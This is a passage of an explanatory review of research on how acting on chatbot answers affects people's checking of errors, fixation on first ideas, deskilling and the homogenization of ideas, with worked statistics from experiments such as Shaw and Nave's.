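# Acting on AI-written answers: effects on human autonomy, skill and the range of new ideas

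## What is the worry about acting on AI-written answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in finished prose. People use them to draft letters, do homework, plan projects and think through decisions, and they often start their own work from the AI's answer. Psychologists, computer scientists, doctors and philosophers have begun to study whether people who work this way reason less, learn less, arrive at more similar ideas, or give up decisions that ought to be theirs. Most of the experiments date from 2024 or later, and most are short.

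Suppose an employee at a chain of garden centres has to plan the spring sales campaign. She describes the job to a chatbot and within a minute has a decent two-page plan, with a loyalty discount, a run of social media posts and a weekend workshop for beginners. She changes the dates, cuts a paragraph and sends it to her manager. People may be uneasy about this for any of four reasons, and the debate gets confused when they don't separate them.

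### Four separate claims

She may not have checked the answer. If the plan puts tomato seedlings on sale weeks before the last frost and she passes it on, she has accepted an error she was competent to catch. Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong or delegating where one should not. An older term, automation bias, is the habit of following a machine's output too readily and discounting evidence against it. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, describes work with these tools as a shift from producing material to "critical integration" of it, which involves deciding when to use AI, how to frame the task and how to judge the result. On that description, checking is a large part of her remaining work.

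The employee may also not have thought of any other plan. Fixation is the tendency of an example or first solution to make other ideas harder to think of, and psychologists were studying it in the 1940s. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) distinguish cognitive fixation, in which a person's own habits of thought put some ideas out of reach, from design fixation, in which people reproduce the surface features of an example they have seen. The employee may know that her weekday customers are mostly retired and come for the café. A campaign based on that fact would look quite different, but nothing in the two pages on her screen reminds her of it. It is unclear whether AI increases or reduces fixation. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) cites one design experiment in which generative AI reduced it and another in which AI-made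 images increased it.

"Cognitive inertia" is a looser term for something similar. In psychology, it means the tendency of a way of thinking to resist change; applied to AI, it means staying with the framing in the AI's answer. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how it might build up over many exchanges, as the user returns to some alternatives, loses sight of others, and grows more confident without learning anything new. That account is a conjecture. The evidence is more about parts of cognitive inertia, chiefly fixation and unchecked acceptance, than about cognitive inertia as a whole.

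A third claim is that repeated cognitive offloading can harm a person's abilities. Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head, such as a note, a calculator or an AI system, and is neither good nor bad in itself. In *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) describes the possible harms with three terms that he credits Berzin and Topol with introducing together. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI does the work through which one would have learned it. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong method or belief from AI errors. The employee risks deskilling if she has already run ten spring campaigns, and never-skilling if this is her first. The two can look identical on a single test. Greengrass suggests telling them apart by retraining, since a person who once had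 the skill should recover it faster than someone who never had it could learn it. He also points out that never-skilling can happen after training, because even a senior doctor is a novice with a disease she has not seen before.

Last, the decision may no longer be her own. Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own goals and judgements and to act on them, though philosophers disagree about what that takes. The plan assumes that the campaign should bring in new customers, but if she had asked herself, she might have preferred to sell more to the existing ones. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reviews earlier work in which opinionated writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards, often without their noticing.

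One of these claims can be true of a person when the others are not. She might check every line of the plan and still be fixated on it. A veteran might send it unread and lose no skill by doing so once. As chatbots make fewer mistakes, accepting their answers unchecked does less damage, but the temptation to stop practising presumably grows.

Another concern, which her case alone doesn't show, is homogenization, where different people's ideas or texts become more alike. If planners at rival chains put the same question to the same chatbot, they may all end up with a discount, some posts and a workshop. This can happen even while each person's work improves. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) cites a short-story experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which access to AI ideas raised individual creativity but narrowed the range of the stories as a set.

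### What is new compared with older tools

People have raised similar worries about calculators, search engines and satellite navigation. A calculator does the arithmetic, but its user has to know which sum to do. A traditional search engine finds documents, but the reader compares them and draws the conclusion. Satellite navigation goes further by choosing the route, but it chooses nothing else. The chatbot gave the employee facts about garden retail, the reasoning from those facts to a plan, and the sentences to persuade her manager.

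The other difference is that a very large number of people now consult the same few sources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. Earlier planners also borrowed ideas, but from many different colleagues, trade magazines and competitors.

Research on the older tools gives only limited guidance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 937 papers, 584 of them empirical. The work on established technology mostly concerns attention, memory and self-control. It includes studies of the "Google effect", in which people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, and studies that link satellite navigation to weaker spatial memory. The work on AI concerns critical thinking and creativity,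 almost always in adults and university students, and rarely cites the older findings. Only 21 of the empirical papers were about AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports. The search ended in August 2025, so the review misses the experiments of the past year. It is also a poor guide to the size of any harm, because Žnidarič and colleagues selected papers on negative effects and did not grade their quality. They note that broader reviews often find trivial overall effects of digital media and treat fears of "digital dementia" as vastly overstated.

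People can benefit from handing work to a tool, but how much skill they must keep depends on how often the tool fails and on who else would catch the failure. If the employee spends the saved afternoon talking to customers, the campaign may be better for it, and Tankelevitch and colleagues ask when "laziness" is simply effort moved to where it does more good. Few people regret doing less long division, but a calculator is almost never wrong. A chatbot can be wrong in fluent and confident prose, and Greengrass argues that the reasoning people hand over may be the same reasoning they need to notice the error.

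### How a language model produces its usual answer

The program behind a chatbot is a large language model: a network of numerical connections whose strengths an algorithm has adjusted, over a vast body of text, until the network became good at predicting what comes next. To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is a product of such steps:

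P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Each token depends on the ones before it, so once "loyalty discount" appears in the text, related ideas become more likely to follow. Models that "reason" before answering write their intermediate steps the same way.

AI answers tend towards the typical for several reasons. A model is more likely to produce what is common in its training text. Developers then have people rate sample answers, and train the model further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. De Freitas and colleagues explain that if the raters favour the familiar, this training narrows the model's responses further. Starting a new conversation does not help much, because the model samples from the same probabilities. Models from different companies also learn from overlapping text, and De Freitas and colleagues cite studies that found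 this clustering around typical answers in dozens of models. The tendency applies to default answers, and a user who asks for something odd can often get it.

A typical answer is often a good one, and nothing in the mathematics forces anyone to adopt it. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) makes this point against purely technical explanations, arguing that the training data explain why outputs are so alike, but not why users fail to notice this and steer away from it. Memory may partly explain this failure. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that reading the model's ideas makes those ideas dominate recall, which suppresses others that the reader could have produced alone.

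### Three comparisons

Whether AI helps or harms a person's abilities depends on which two scores one compares. In the hypothetical example below, two groups of trainee planners practise for a month, one with a chatbot and one without, and then all take a test without AI. The scores are invented.

| Group | Before | During practice | Test without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practised with a chatbot | 50 | 80 | 58 |
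| Practised without one | 50 | 60 | 66 |

The first comparison, 80 against 60, measures performance with AI. It shows that the chatbot improves people's work while they have it, which is what an employer may care about most, but it doesn't show whether they learn.

When the AI is taken away, the chatbot group's score drops from 80 to 58. The drop proves little, since people do worse without most tools they are used to. These trainees are still better planners than they were a month earlier, when they scored 50.

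The chatbot's effect on their learning becomes clear only in comparison with people who never had it. The comparison group's unaided performance, meaning how well they do with no AI available, rose by 16 points, twice the gain of the chatbot group. That shortfall is partial never-skilling. Deskilling takes more evidence to establish. A researcher needs experienced planners, a record of how well they worked before AI arrived, and similar colleagues who carried on without it, because skills can also decline through age, boredom or a change of duties.

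Good work done with AI can hide a weakness in the person's own skills. Greengrass cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in formal instruction, in which unrestricted AI improved students' performance during practice, but poorer performance followed once the AI was removed. He adds that nobody has yet established the same effect for AI that supports clinical decisions.

Four statistical terms recur in this research. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ only in the treatment they get and by luck. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 30% to 24% is a fall of six percentage points, or one fifth of the original figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Cohen's d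 is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by "6%" three months after AI support was introduced. It is unclear whether this means six percentage points or 6% of the original rate.

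### How experts rank the risk

Specialists in AI risk rank overreliance in the middle of their concerns or near the bottom, depending on the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In this kind of study, participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing one another's ratings and reasons. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth of 24 risks when all the experts chose up to three that most concerned them for the next five years, but 20th when experts rated the severity of the risks within their own fields.

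Saeri and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the gap. Risks outside an expert's own field may stand out more, or the experts may care about harms that the severity scale does not fully capture. The scale gives some support to the second reason. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democratic norms, but not loss of skill or judgement. Its top level begins at more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars. One participant wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing", and that kind of harm is hard to rate on such a scale.

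The category also fits the garden-centre case poorly. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots and criminals exploiting users' trust. People becoming "cognitively enfeebled" comes under a separate heading, loss of human agency and autonomy. The homogenization of culture comes under another, the devaluation of human effort.

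## How often do people accept an AI's answer without checking it?

Researchers can measure overreliance by giving people a chatbot designed to be wrong some of the time. In the best-known experiments of this kind, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it about three-quarters of the time. This figure covers only people who opened the chatbot, and some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

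### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Shaw and Nave preregistered all three, filing their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Participants took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous puzzle from the original test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which is easy to work out for anyone who stops to doubt the first answer.

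In the first experiment, 359 people came to a university laboratory and answered seven puzzles of this type. A third of them worked alone. The rest could choose to use a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random for each puzzle, with a short and confident explanation.

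Participants opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. Those who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Compared with working alone, that is a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14. Average confidence was 65% without the chatbot and 77% with it, and it was not significantly lower among people who had been given more wrong answers.

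The second experiment added a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for half of its 485 participants. The limit lowered scores by similar amounts whether the chatbot was right, wrong or absent. Part of the drop came from unfinished puzzles, because Shaw and Nave counted a timeout as an error. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit still got 71% of puzzles right when it was accurate, but only 12% when it was wrong.

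In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% in the comparison group. Because these participants received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which caused the difference. The feedback may matter more, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes.

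People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, measured here with a two-minute test) were less likely to follow them, at least in the pooled data. So were people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These are correlations, and the one with intelligence may exist simply because people who can solve a puzzle themselves can notice when the chatbot gets it wrong.

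### What the 73% and the 80% count

Press reports put the share of wrong answers that people accepted at either 73% or 80%, and both numbers come from the paper. In the first experiment, participants who opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer from it followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments pooled, including the one with rewards and feedback, the share was 73.2%. In the rest of the pooled cases, people overrode the chatbot and either got the puzzle right (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

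Both numbers are shares of the puzzles on which participants opened the chatbot, not of people or of all puzzles. In the first experiment, participants opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). They chose when to open it, presumably more often when they were stuck.

The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people are tempted to give even without it. A participant who thinks "10 cents", asks the chatbot and reads "10 cents" has had a mistake confirmed, but hasn't given up their own judgement. This must have happened fairly often, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect, because both who had access to it and when it was wrong were randomised.

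Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, as distinct from cognitive offloading, in which the person goes on thinking. They inferred which had occurred from people's answers, counting it as surrender when someone followed a wrong answer and as offloading when someone corrected it. By this measure, a person who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing has surrendered. This behaviour is hard to distinguish from automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the 1990s, and in particular from errors of commission, where someone follows a machine's bad recommendation. Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes deeper because the person stops deliberating altogether. That may be true, but showing it would require evidence of what people were thinking. It is also unclear what causes the effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026),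 a review, points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's human-like manner produces it.

A follow-up study used a different task to avoid the problem of tempting answers. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got nearly all of these questions wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In the last experiment, which displayed the AI's answer automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%.

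People with AI therefore answered more questions but got fewer right. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must have abandoned a correct answer, or never looked for one, because the AI gave them a wrong one. In the one experiment where researchers measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI.

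Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be called sensible delegation because the advice was so bad. That seems too strong, since the participants had little way of knowing how bad it was. When a wrong answer carried no penalty, entering the AI's guess was at least as good a bet as "I don't know". In some versions a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so it made sense to answer whenever the answer seemed more likely right than wrong. Most people who use chatbots would expect their answers to be right more often than not. Payment did make people consult the AI less and get more answers right, but those with AI available still declined to answer far less often than those without it.

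### When does deference pay?

Shaw and Nave say themselves that surrender is not always irrational, and their numbers allow a rough test. Suppose the AI is right with probability p. Access to it adds about 25 points when it is right and takes away about 15 when it is wrong, so the average change in a person's score is

25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

This is positive whenever p is above 15/40, or 0.375. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, which gives a gain of 5 points. Participants who had it scored about that much higher overall than those who didn't. An AI that is right 95% of the time would add 23 points. Today's chatbots rarely fail on puzzles like the bat and ball, so Shaw and Nave had to make theirs give wrong answers. By this calculation, deferring to a good model is rational.

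The threshold depends, however, on how well people do on their own. In the third experiment, each person attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, so the calculation can be repeated for people with and without rewards and feedback. The last column below is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

| Experiment and group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Break-even value of p |
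|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.36 |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.31 |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.53 |

When people had an incentive to try and got feedback on their performance, they had less to gain from the AI and more to lose, and an AI that was right half the time no longer helped them. These estimates of how accurate an AI must be to help are rough, because each person did only one puzzle without it, but it makes sense that an expert would need a more accurate AI than a novice does.

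The calculation also compares having a chatbot with not having one, but most people already have one and only decide whether to check its answers. Someone who accepted its right answers and caught its wrong ones would keep the 25-point gain and avoid the 15-point loss. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on how long it takes and how often it finds an error. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred answers, a person has to check a hundred on average to find one error, and may well have stopped paying attention by then.

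The threshold rises if the AI tends to fail on the questions that matter most, or if its errors are harder to catch than a person's own. High stakes alone don't raise it, because people working alone make serious mistakes too. Suppose each correct answer lost by using the AI does ten times as much harm as each one gained does good. The average change becomes 25p − 150(1 − p), and the AI has to be right about 86% of the time to break even. The confidence results suggest that the AI's errors may be hard to catch, since a person who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to ask a colleague about it.

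The sum also leaves out any effect on learning, because it counts only the answers people gave that day.

### People whose job is to check

Checking was optional in these experiments, but much office work with AI now consists of checking its output. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people find an AI's mistakes when that is their only task. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table appeared below a figure for a given year and category of emissions, which was attributed to an AI, and the workers had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

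The share of errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the task's rules about valid values, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. People spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Many of those who missed errors therefore seem to have checked the suggestion and still not seen the problem, rather than clicking through. Telling people to be careful is less likely to prevent this than to prevent them from accepting answers unchecked.

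Beck and colleagues also varied three features of the task:

- **The AI's early record.** For some workers the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others all wrong. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. Earlier research on "algorithm aversion" had found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it fail.
- **The effort of correcting.** Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer figures that were in fact correct, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for the others).
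- **A bonus.** Half of the workers heard that the most accurate tenth would earn an extra £0.75. Their accuracy did not improve.

The workers' attitudes mattered more than any of these factors. Those who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken that survey. Scepticism was also not randomly assigned, so it may go along with some other trait that makes people good at the task.

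The experiment had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it cannot show that the AI's figures caused the misses. The workers might have misread the same tables on their own. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, did include a group that saw no suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than people who saw none. Professional knowledge helped a little. When the AI gave only a label, with no explanation, tutors got 66% of those questions wrong and online workers about 76%.

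People also follow an AI on questions of judgement, which may have no correct figure to look up. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants for 16 occupations, with recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured candidates of some races. People showed little bias without recommendations, but when the AI was severely biased, their choices matched its picks about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

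The evidence on whether money makes people check more is mixed. Beck and colleagues found no effect, and suggest that the workers were already doing their best or that a bonus for the top tenth seemed out of reach. The payments that did change behaviour were made for each answer. In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned payment scheme significantly reduced overreliance, but warns that badly designed schemes can make performance worse. The task probably matters as well as the money, since people may redo a puzzle for a reward but still can't check emissions accounting they don't understand. This is my interpretation, and it would need a direct test.

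### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys cover the real work that these experiments leave out. In the most widely reported one, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), 319 people in office and professional jobs gave 936 examples of using AI at work. They said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples, and mostly felt that such thinking took less effort with AI than without. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in their own ability.

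The 59% measures what respondents considered critical thinking, which could include setting a goal or rewording a prompt as well as testing code or looking up a claim elsewhere, so it isn't a rate of checking. Respondents also gave their examples from memory. All of them used AI at least once a week, so the survey has no comparison group of people who don't.

News coverage claimed more than the data showed. The headline of Berger (2025), *AI might already be warping our brains*, presents "atrophied and unprepared" judgement as a new study's warning. Lee and colleagues did not test anyone's judgement. The phrase comes from their paper's introduction, where they summarise an older argument by Lisanne Bainbridge about automation in general.

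*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more said they used it more, and heavier users reported less reflection, less critical thinking and less desire to understand their coursework. The link was strongest for reflection. In the study's statistical model, a student one standard deviation above another in AI use scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection. Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people also linked heavier use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking.

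The survey by Choudhuri and colleagues shows associations, not causes, as they acknowledge in their limitations, so it can't establish that AI use wears critical thinking down. They write of "effects" throughout, and their diagram has arrows running from trust to use and from use to thinking, but they drew those arrows before they analysed the data. Their model estimates how strong each link is on the assumption that the arrows point the right way.

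The causation could run the other way. Students who don't much enjoy working things out have more reason to hand their coursework to a chatbot, and would report less reflection even without chatbots. Shaw and Nave's first experiment gives this explanation some support, because participants with a lower need for cognition opened the chatbot more often. Need for cognition is a fairly stable trait, and a few minutes with a chatbot are unlikely to have changed it. A third factor could also explain both the AI use and the lower reflection. A student with a job and five courses may use AI more and reflect less because she is short of time, and people at work may use AI most for routine tasks that need little thought.

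People's reports of how critically they think could also be wrong in either direction. To report accurately, they have to notice when they haven't thought critically, and in the experiments they felt surer of their answers with AI even when the answers were wrong. Heavy users may not notice what they accept without checking, in which case surveys understate the problem. Or they may have read so much about AI making people lazy that they rate themselves as less critical than they are.

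## Why does a first AI suggestion limit the ideas that follow?

An AI's answer can be correct and still make it harder to think of something better. Psychologists knew long before chatbots that an example or an early success can have this effect, and most explanations of fixation on AI answers draw on their work. Few experiments have tested AI itself, and their results are mixed.

### Fixation before AI

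In a classic experiment published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems like this, people get jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The same method works, but filling the 23 and pouring off 3 is quicker. People who have practised the long method typically keep trying it, even on problems where it fails, as Smith, Ward and Schumacher note in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (1993). Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

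David Jansson and Steven Smith introduced the term "design fixation" in 1991. They asked engineering students and professional designers to design objects such as a spill-proof disposable cup and a measuring cup for blind people, and showed some of them an example first. Those who saw the example were more likely to reproduce its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been told to avoid. The example measuring cup lacked an overflow device, an important omission, and people who saw it tended to leave one out too. Some later attempts to repeat these results failed, and designers in some professions may be more prone to fixation than others.

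Jansson and Smith's participants may have copied the example because it solved the problem and they couldn't think of another solution. Smith, Ward and Schumacher therefore chose a task with nothing to solve. They asked 94 psychology students to imagine a planet like Earth and draw as many new creatures for it as they could in 20 minutes. Just over half first spent 90 seconds looking at three creatures the researchers had drawn, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail. The researchers then took the drawings away. The other students sat quietly for the 90 seconds.

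Students who had seen the examples gave tails to an average of 37% of their creatures, compared with 15% for the other students. The figures for antennae were 17% and 5%. Four legs were only slightly more common (19% against 14%), a difference that could be due to chance. The students also designed toys, and again copied features of the examples. In a second experiment, 23 minutes of other work between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken the copying.

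The students might have assumed the researchers wanted creatures like the examples. A third experiment tested this with 80 students in four equal groups. One group saw no examples, and the other three saw the same examples with different instructions. The table gives the average share of each student's creatures that had each feature.

| Group | Tail | Four legs | Antennae | Average of the three |
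|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No examples | 16% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| Examples, usual instructions | 34% | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be as different as possible | 53% | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Examples, told to produce similar ideas | 62% | 39% | 31% | 44% |

Telling students to avoid the examples did not reduce the copying. Telling them to imitate the examples increased it, so the students given the usual instructions can't already have been trying to. Smith and colleagues conclude that people copy without meaning to. However, the groups were small, and the difference between the first two rows fell just short of statistical significance in this experiment.

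Research on memory has found that people who memorise a list and then get some of its items as hints recall fewer of the remaining items. The hints seem to keep coming to mind and get in the way. Smith and colleagues suggest that examples crowd out other ideas in the same way. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because students who saw examples drew as many creatures as those who didn't, about three each. The examples changed what the students drew, but no one can observe the ideas they might otherwise have had.

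### A typical answer that blocks other ideas

De Freitas and colleagues apply this explanation to AI. They argue that a language model's early output clusters around typical ideas, and that reading it then makes alternatives harder to recall. They limit the claim to "naive" use, in which people adopt the model's output with little effort of their own.

The evidence for the first step is good. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) collected ten ideas for fitness products from each of 99 people and each of 99 separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted every idea into 28 categories covering the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, compared with about nine for ten GPT-4o sessions and about four for the newer GPT-5.6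 Sol. Ten identical ideas would have covered three.

After the first idea, however, GPT-4o was no more repetitive than a person. With each further idea, people and the model both added about one new category out of a possible three. The model's weakness is therefore mainly in its first idea, which is all a user gets when asking for one suggestion. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that short prompts containing surprising or negative keywords moved models somewhat away from their usual solutions, though the models still returned to familiar kinds of idea.

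The second step has much weaker support. De Freitas and colleagues cite Smith, Ward and Schumacher for it, but no experiment in which people read AI output. The extrapolation is reasonable because the memory effect doesn't depend on who made the example. But looking at three sketches for 90 seconds, as a student does, is different from using a chatbot at work, where an employee can question it, reject its plan and ask for ten more.

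### Keeping the framing and dropping the ideas

An answer also contains assumptions about what the problem is, and a reader may keep them even if she rejects every idea in the answer. The garden-centre employee could reject the discount, the posts and the workshop and still spend the afternoon looking for ways to attract new customers, because that was the goal of the chatbot's plan.

Some evidence for this comes from research without AI. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people examples whose shared features all related to hostility. People then designed things with hostile features that appeared in none of the examples, so they had picked up the theme as well as the specific features.

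There is little evidence about the effect of AI's framing in particular. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* uses a single questionnaire to measure how far people anchor on an AI's first suggestion, so it can't show how the suggestion affected their thinking. A direct test would give people AI answers that contain equally good ideas but define the problem differently, then check which definition people's own ideas follow. None of the experiments below did this.

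### Stopping because the draft is good enough

People may also produce fewer alternatives because they stop working sooner, even when nothing blocks their memory. A person who could easily think of a better plan may decide that the one on the screen is good enough.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* with 219 professional and student artists in China. Each artist made two illustrations of passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each and the chance of a large cash prize for the best work. Of these artists, 168 made the first illustration without AI and could use an image generator for the second. The other 51 made both without AI, so the researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of doing the task a second time. The artists recorded their work, and experts who didn't know who had used AI scored each picture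 as it looked at each 15-minute mark, from 0 to 100.

Artists who used AI reached an average of 53 points after 15 minutes, a level that had taken them an hour without it. They gained little after that, and by 60 minutes, another 15 minutes of work brought no measurable improvement. Without AI, the pictures kept improving for about two hours. Among artists who worked for the full time, pictures made with and without AI no longer differed significantly in quality.

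Access to AI cut the artists' average working time by 24 minutes, and many of those using it finished after about an hour. Their willingness to continue doesn't seem to have changed. With or without AI, they were more likely to stop when the previous 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and they reached that point sooner with AI.

Chen and colleagues call the result a "mediocrity trap" and report that 36% of the artists scored lower when they used AI. That figure overstates the harm, because each artist illustrated two different passages and some would have scored lower the second time anyway. Even among artists who never had AI, scores on the two pictures were only moderately correlated (0.43). Average quality rose slightly with AI, but the increase could be due to chance.

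This is good evidence that AI leads people to stop earlier, but only indirect evidence about the range of their ideas, because the experts scored quality and did not record how many concepts each artist considered. Spending more time on a picture was associated with a better result only when artists worked without AI. Chen and colleagues suggest that with AI, quality depended mainly on the initial concept. If so, the artists would have gained more from trying a second concept than from polishing the first.

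### Is AI worse than a web search?

If any example can cause fixation, an experiment that compares AI only with no help can't show that AI is the problem. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) also compared AI with image search. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch characters for a kind and caring chatbot. Everyone saw an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. A third of them then worked without further help, a third could search Google Images, and a third could use the image generator Midjourney V4, the default version when the study took place in May 2023.

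The researchers counted how many of the robot's features reappeared in each sketch. By their estimates, converted into percentages, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the features when people had no help, 33% with Google Images and 35% with Midjourney. People using either tool stayed closer to the example than people without one. The two-point difference between the tools is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, although Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues conclude that AI caused more fixation than image search did. People with Google Images produced the fewest sketches.

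The prompts help to explain why people who used Midjourney still fixated on the example robot. Participants wrote 117 prompts, and two-thirds of them used words from the brief, such as "kind" and "caring", or terms such as "robot" and "chatbot". In response, 44% of the images Midjourney produced were humanoid robots similar to the example. Participants had taken their idea of the task from the brief and the example and put it into their prompts, so some of their fixation was in place before the AI produced anything.

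Other participants moved away from the original robot but became attached to what the AI showed them. One typed "goddess" and then drew three similar women's faces, all close to Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call this "fixation displacement". Their score counts only features of the original robot, so it rates these sketches as nearly free of fixation and probably understates how much people copied from the AI. It would also miss copying from Google Images.

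Examples made by other people also involve a trade-off. Reviewing research on design contests, De Freitas and colleagues report that entrants who can see the leading submissions produce better work on average, but less original work, than those who can't.

AI could still cause more fixation than other sources in practice. Its output is usually complete and polished, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which finished examples caused more fixation than rough or partial ones. A chatbot is also quick to consult, so people may turn to it before they have any ideas of their own. These reasons are plausible, but the one experiment here that compared fixation under AI and web search found almost no difference, though it was small and used an old image generator.

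### What happens to people's own ideas?

Other experiments looked at what people produce during or after work with AI. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments in support of a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write at least three ideas of their own first. The ideas of those who started with AI overlapped more with the AI's, scoring 0.90 on a measure of shared wording against 0.65 for the others. The design produced some of that difference, because the second group had to write their first ideas before seeing any of the AI's. The first group submitted fewer ideas, an average of 3.9 against 5.6, but this could be due to chance. The groups did not differ significantly in how varied each person's ideas were.

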